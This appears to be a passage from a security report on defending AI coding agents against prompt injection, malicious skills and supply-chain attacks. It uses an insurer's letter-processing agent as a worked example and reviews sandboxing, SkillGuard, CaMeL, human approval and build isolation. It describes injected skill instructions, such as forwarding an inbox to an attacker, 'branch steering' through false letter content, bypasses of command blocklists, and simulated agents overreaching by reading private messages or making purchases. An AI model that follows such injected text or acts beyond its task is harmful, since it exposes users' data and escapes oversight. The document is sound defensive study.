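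Lists of forbidden commands offer little protection. Rashidi describes a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which a language model looked for commands that had the same effect as the forbidden ones. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable. A list of permitted commands avoids much of this problem, unless it includes a general-purpose program such as Python, which can do almost anything.

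Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 38.2% currently used a sandbox, while 51.5% never had. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight had trouble with network connections, eight with having to set up their tools again, and seven with sharing files. The survey was informal and drew on Prasakis's professional and university contacts, many of whom worked in security, so use among developers in general may be lower.

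Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, to make isolation more convenient. It keeps the agent's credentials in a proxy outside the microVM. But it automatically shares the developer's working folder, so the agent can read or delete anything in it, including any passwords the developer has left there.

Isolation can also save time. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because the agent no longer needed permission for actions inside the boundary. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", since someone has to configure each new capability.

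### Permissions for skills

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built *SkillGuard*, a permission system similar to the one on Android phones. Each skill comes with a list of the permissions it needs, such as reading files or sending data to a website. Before each tool call runs, SkillGuard compares it with that list. For shell commands, a second model first works out what the command and any scripts it uses would do.

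The researchers tested 50 skills with three coding agents. They added harmful instructions to each skill in two versions, one that blended in with the normal steps and one that was obvious. Each cell below gives the result without SkillGuard, then with it.

| Agent and model | Blended attacks that worked | Obvious attacks that worked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
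| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

SkillGuard roughly halved the success rate of obvious attacks, but it increased token use by 24.7% across the three agents. Codex fared worse than the average, completing about a fifth fewer tasks and taking almost twice as long with SkillGuard. Attacks on Claude Code had low success rates partly because it often failed to finish complicated tasks, including harmful ones.

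Many of the attacks that still worked used permissions the skill already had. One email skill needed permission to send messages, so SkillGuard did not stop it from forwarding the whole inbox to an attacker. Another attack changed politically sensitive words in a document, which requires the same permissions as ordinary editing. Limits on recipients or web addresses would help with the first attack but not the second.

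The researchers wrote the permission lists themselves after studying the clean version of each skill. This is a good model of an attacker who hijacks an existing skill whose permission list stays the same. But someone who publishes a new malicious skill could list every permission the attack needs and hope that users accept them. On the other hand, the tests automatically approved every listed permission, and a careful user might refuse some.

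*Agent Skill Security* (2026) describes a different approach, which labels sensitive data and tracks where it goes. The approach blocked 200 of 250 attacks. In all 50 that succeeded, the model had reworded the data, so the label no longer matched. The insurer would have this problem constantly, because its skill's only purpose is to reword medical letters.

*APEX* (2026) reports much better results from checking an agent's actions as it carries them out. Only 0.56% of attacks succeeded on SkillInject, the benchmark that SkillGuard's developers also used. SkillGuard's results varied too widely between models to show how much better APEX is.

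### Keeping letters from choosing actions

Some designs prevent untrusted text from adding steps to an agent's plan. In CaMeL, one model writes a short program from the user's request without seeing any outside content. A second model reads that content but can't call tools. For the insurer, the program might look like this:

```
letter = read_letter(case)                       # untrusted
facts  = reading_model("find the treatment and diagnosis", letter)
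policy = look_up_policy(case)

if policy covers facts.treatment for facts.diagnosis:
    file_approval(case, facts.treatment)
else:
    send_to_clerk(case)
```

A letter with hidden instructions to email the patient's records would have no effect, because the program contains no step that sends email. But a letter with a false diagnosis could still lead to an approval. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this "branch steering", since the attacker influences which planned steps the program takes. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) examines a related attack in which the agent calls the right tool with a value the attacker chose, such as the wrong treatment.

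Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where a coordinating agent assigns tasks to other agents. Protecting each agent separately left a gap, because the coordinator could copy website text into its instructions to a second agent, which then treated that text as trusted. The researchers closed the gap by making agents pass outside text separately from instructions. *SPA* (2026) tested a similar approach, in which the agent plans first and a further check can stop untrusted data from reaching sensitive tools.

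| Protection | Attacks that worked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL for each agent | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points fewer |
| CaMeL with separate channels between agents | 12.9% → 0.0% | 24.8 percentage points fewer |
| SPA, effect of the data check | 0.4% → 0% | 53.0% → 29.0% |

The CaMeL figures are averages across five models, and the task losses come from a separate benchmark without attacks. The two strongest models lost only 13.4 points when CaMeL protected each agent, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

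SPA's data check added little protection in this test relative to the number of trials it blocked. It prevented the four attacks, out of 949 attempts, that still succeeded without it, but it stopped about 53% of all trials before they could run, usually because a plan passed outside data to a sensitive tool. The insurer's agent has to pass such data in every case, since it takes the name of the treatment from the letter and puts it in the approval. Its developers would need an exception for values they have checked in some other way, such as against a list of treatments the policy covers.

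These attack rates are also less informative for newer models. Researchers tested all three designs in the table on the AgentDojo benchmark or an adaptation of it. In the CaMeL test, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection. Most of the successful attacks behind the 12.9% rate were against the older models GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt their attacks to a model would probably do better.

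*APPA* (2026) left AgentDojo out for this reason and used longer workplace tasks. With APPA's controls turned off, 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with none when they were on. The controls let an agent look for another route after a blocked action.

These designs protect against malicious text but not against a hijacked library, whose code can run without following the plan. Chu argues more generally that a control in one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another.

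### When people approve too much

Approval is supposed to catch harmful actions that the other layers permit, but people are often bad at it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts.

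An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting this classifier as a replacement for manual approval, and testers may have been less careful in an artificial project than with their own code, but the gap is very large. In a separate test with attacks designed to fool it, the classifier missed 7% even after improvements.

The insurer's clerks may have more in common with the participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones.

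Another group first wrote standing rules for four types of action. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. As a result, they blocked fewer unrequested actions than the first group. Some of these actions were arguably helpful, so approving them wasn't always careless, but the rules didn't set the firm limits that Yan had hoped to test.

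Too many prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks disabled. Nearly half of active users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules covered Python or similar programs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" choices quietly expand what an agent can do.

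Some approval prompts don't give users enough information to decide well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run.

The insurer would probably do better with fewer approval requests and more information in each. It could ask a clerk to review only expensive or unusual treatments, with the relevant page of the letter displayed next to the policy rule. The insurer should also record what the agent does, so that it can find out which patients were affected if something goes wrong. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions, while 53% restricted what agents could access.

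### Build and release machines

A well-isolated agent is still unsafe if an attacker controls the machine that builds it. The insurer's build machine downloads every package, runs other people's code during installation and testing, and may hold the credential for replacing the live agent. Malware that stole this credential could let an attacker replace the agent with a version that has none of the limits described above. For a software publisher, the damage can spread to every customer, as happened when LiteLLM's compromised scanner exposed its publishing token in March.

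The November malware also requested identity tokens from GitHub's automated jobs. According to Read, this works only if a job has permission to request them. If the company's Azure account trusts the job, an attacker can exchange the token for access to Azure.

The insurer can reduce this risk by splitting the work between two machines. The first downloads packages, runs tests and scanners, and builds the agent, with no access to release credentials or live systems. The second receives the finished files and their fingerprints. It runs none of the outside code, and only its job can request the short-lived token that deploys the agent. The first machine needs network access, but the insurer can limit that access to its package mirror and code repository.

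This separation wouldn't catch malware that the first machine had built into the agent, so the running agent needs its own limits. It also fails if an attacker can rewrite the release process, as the October attacker did with the LiteLLM owner's token. The insurer should therefore not let any automated job or coding agent change that process, and should require a second person to confirm changes with a credential that isn't stored on either machine.
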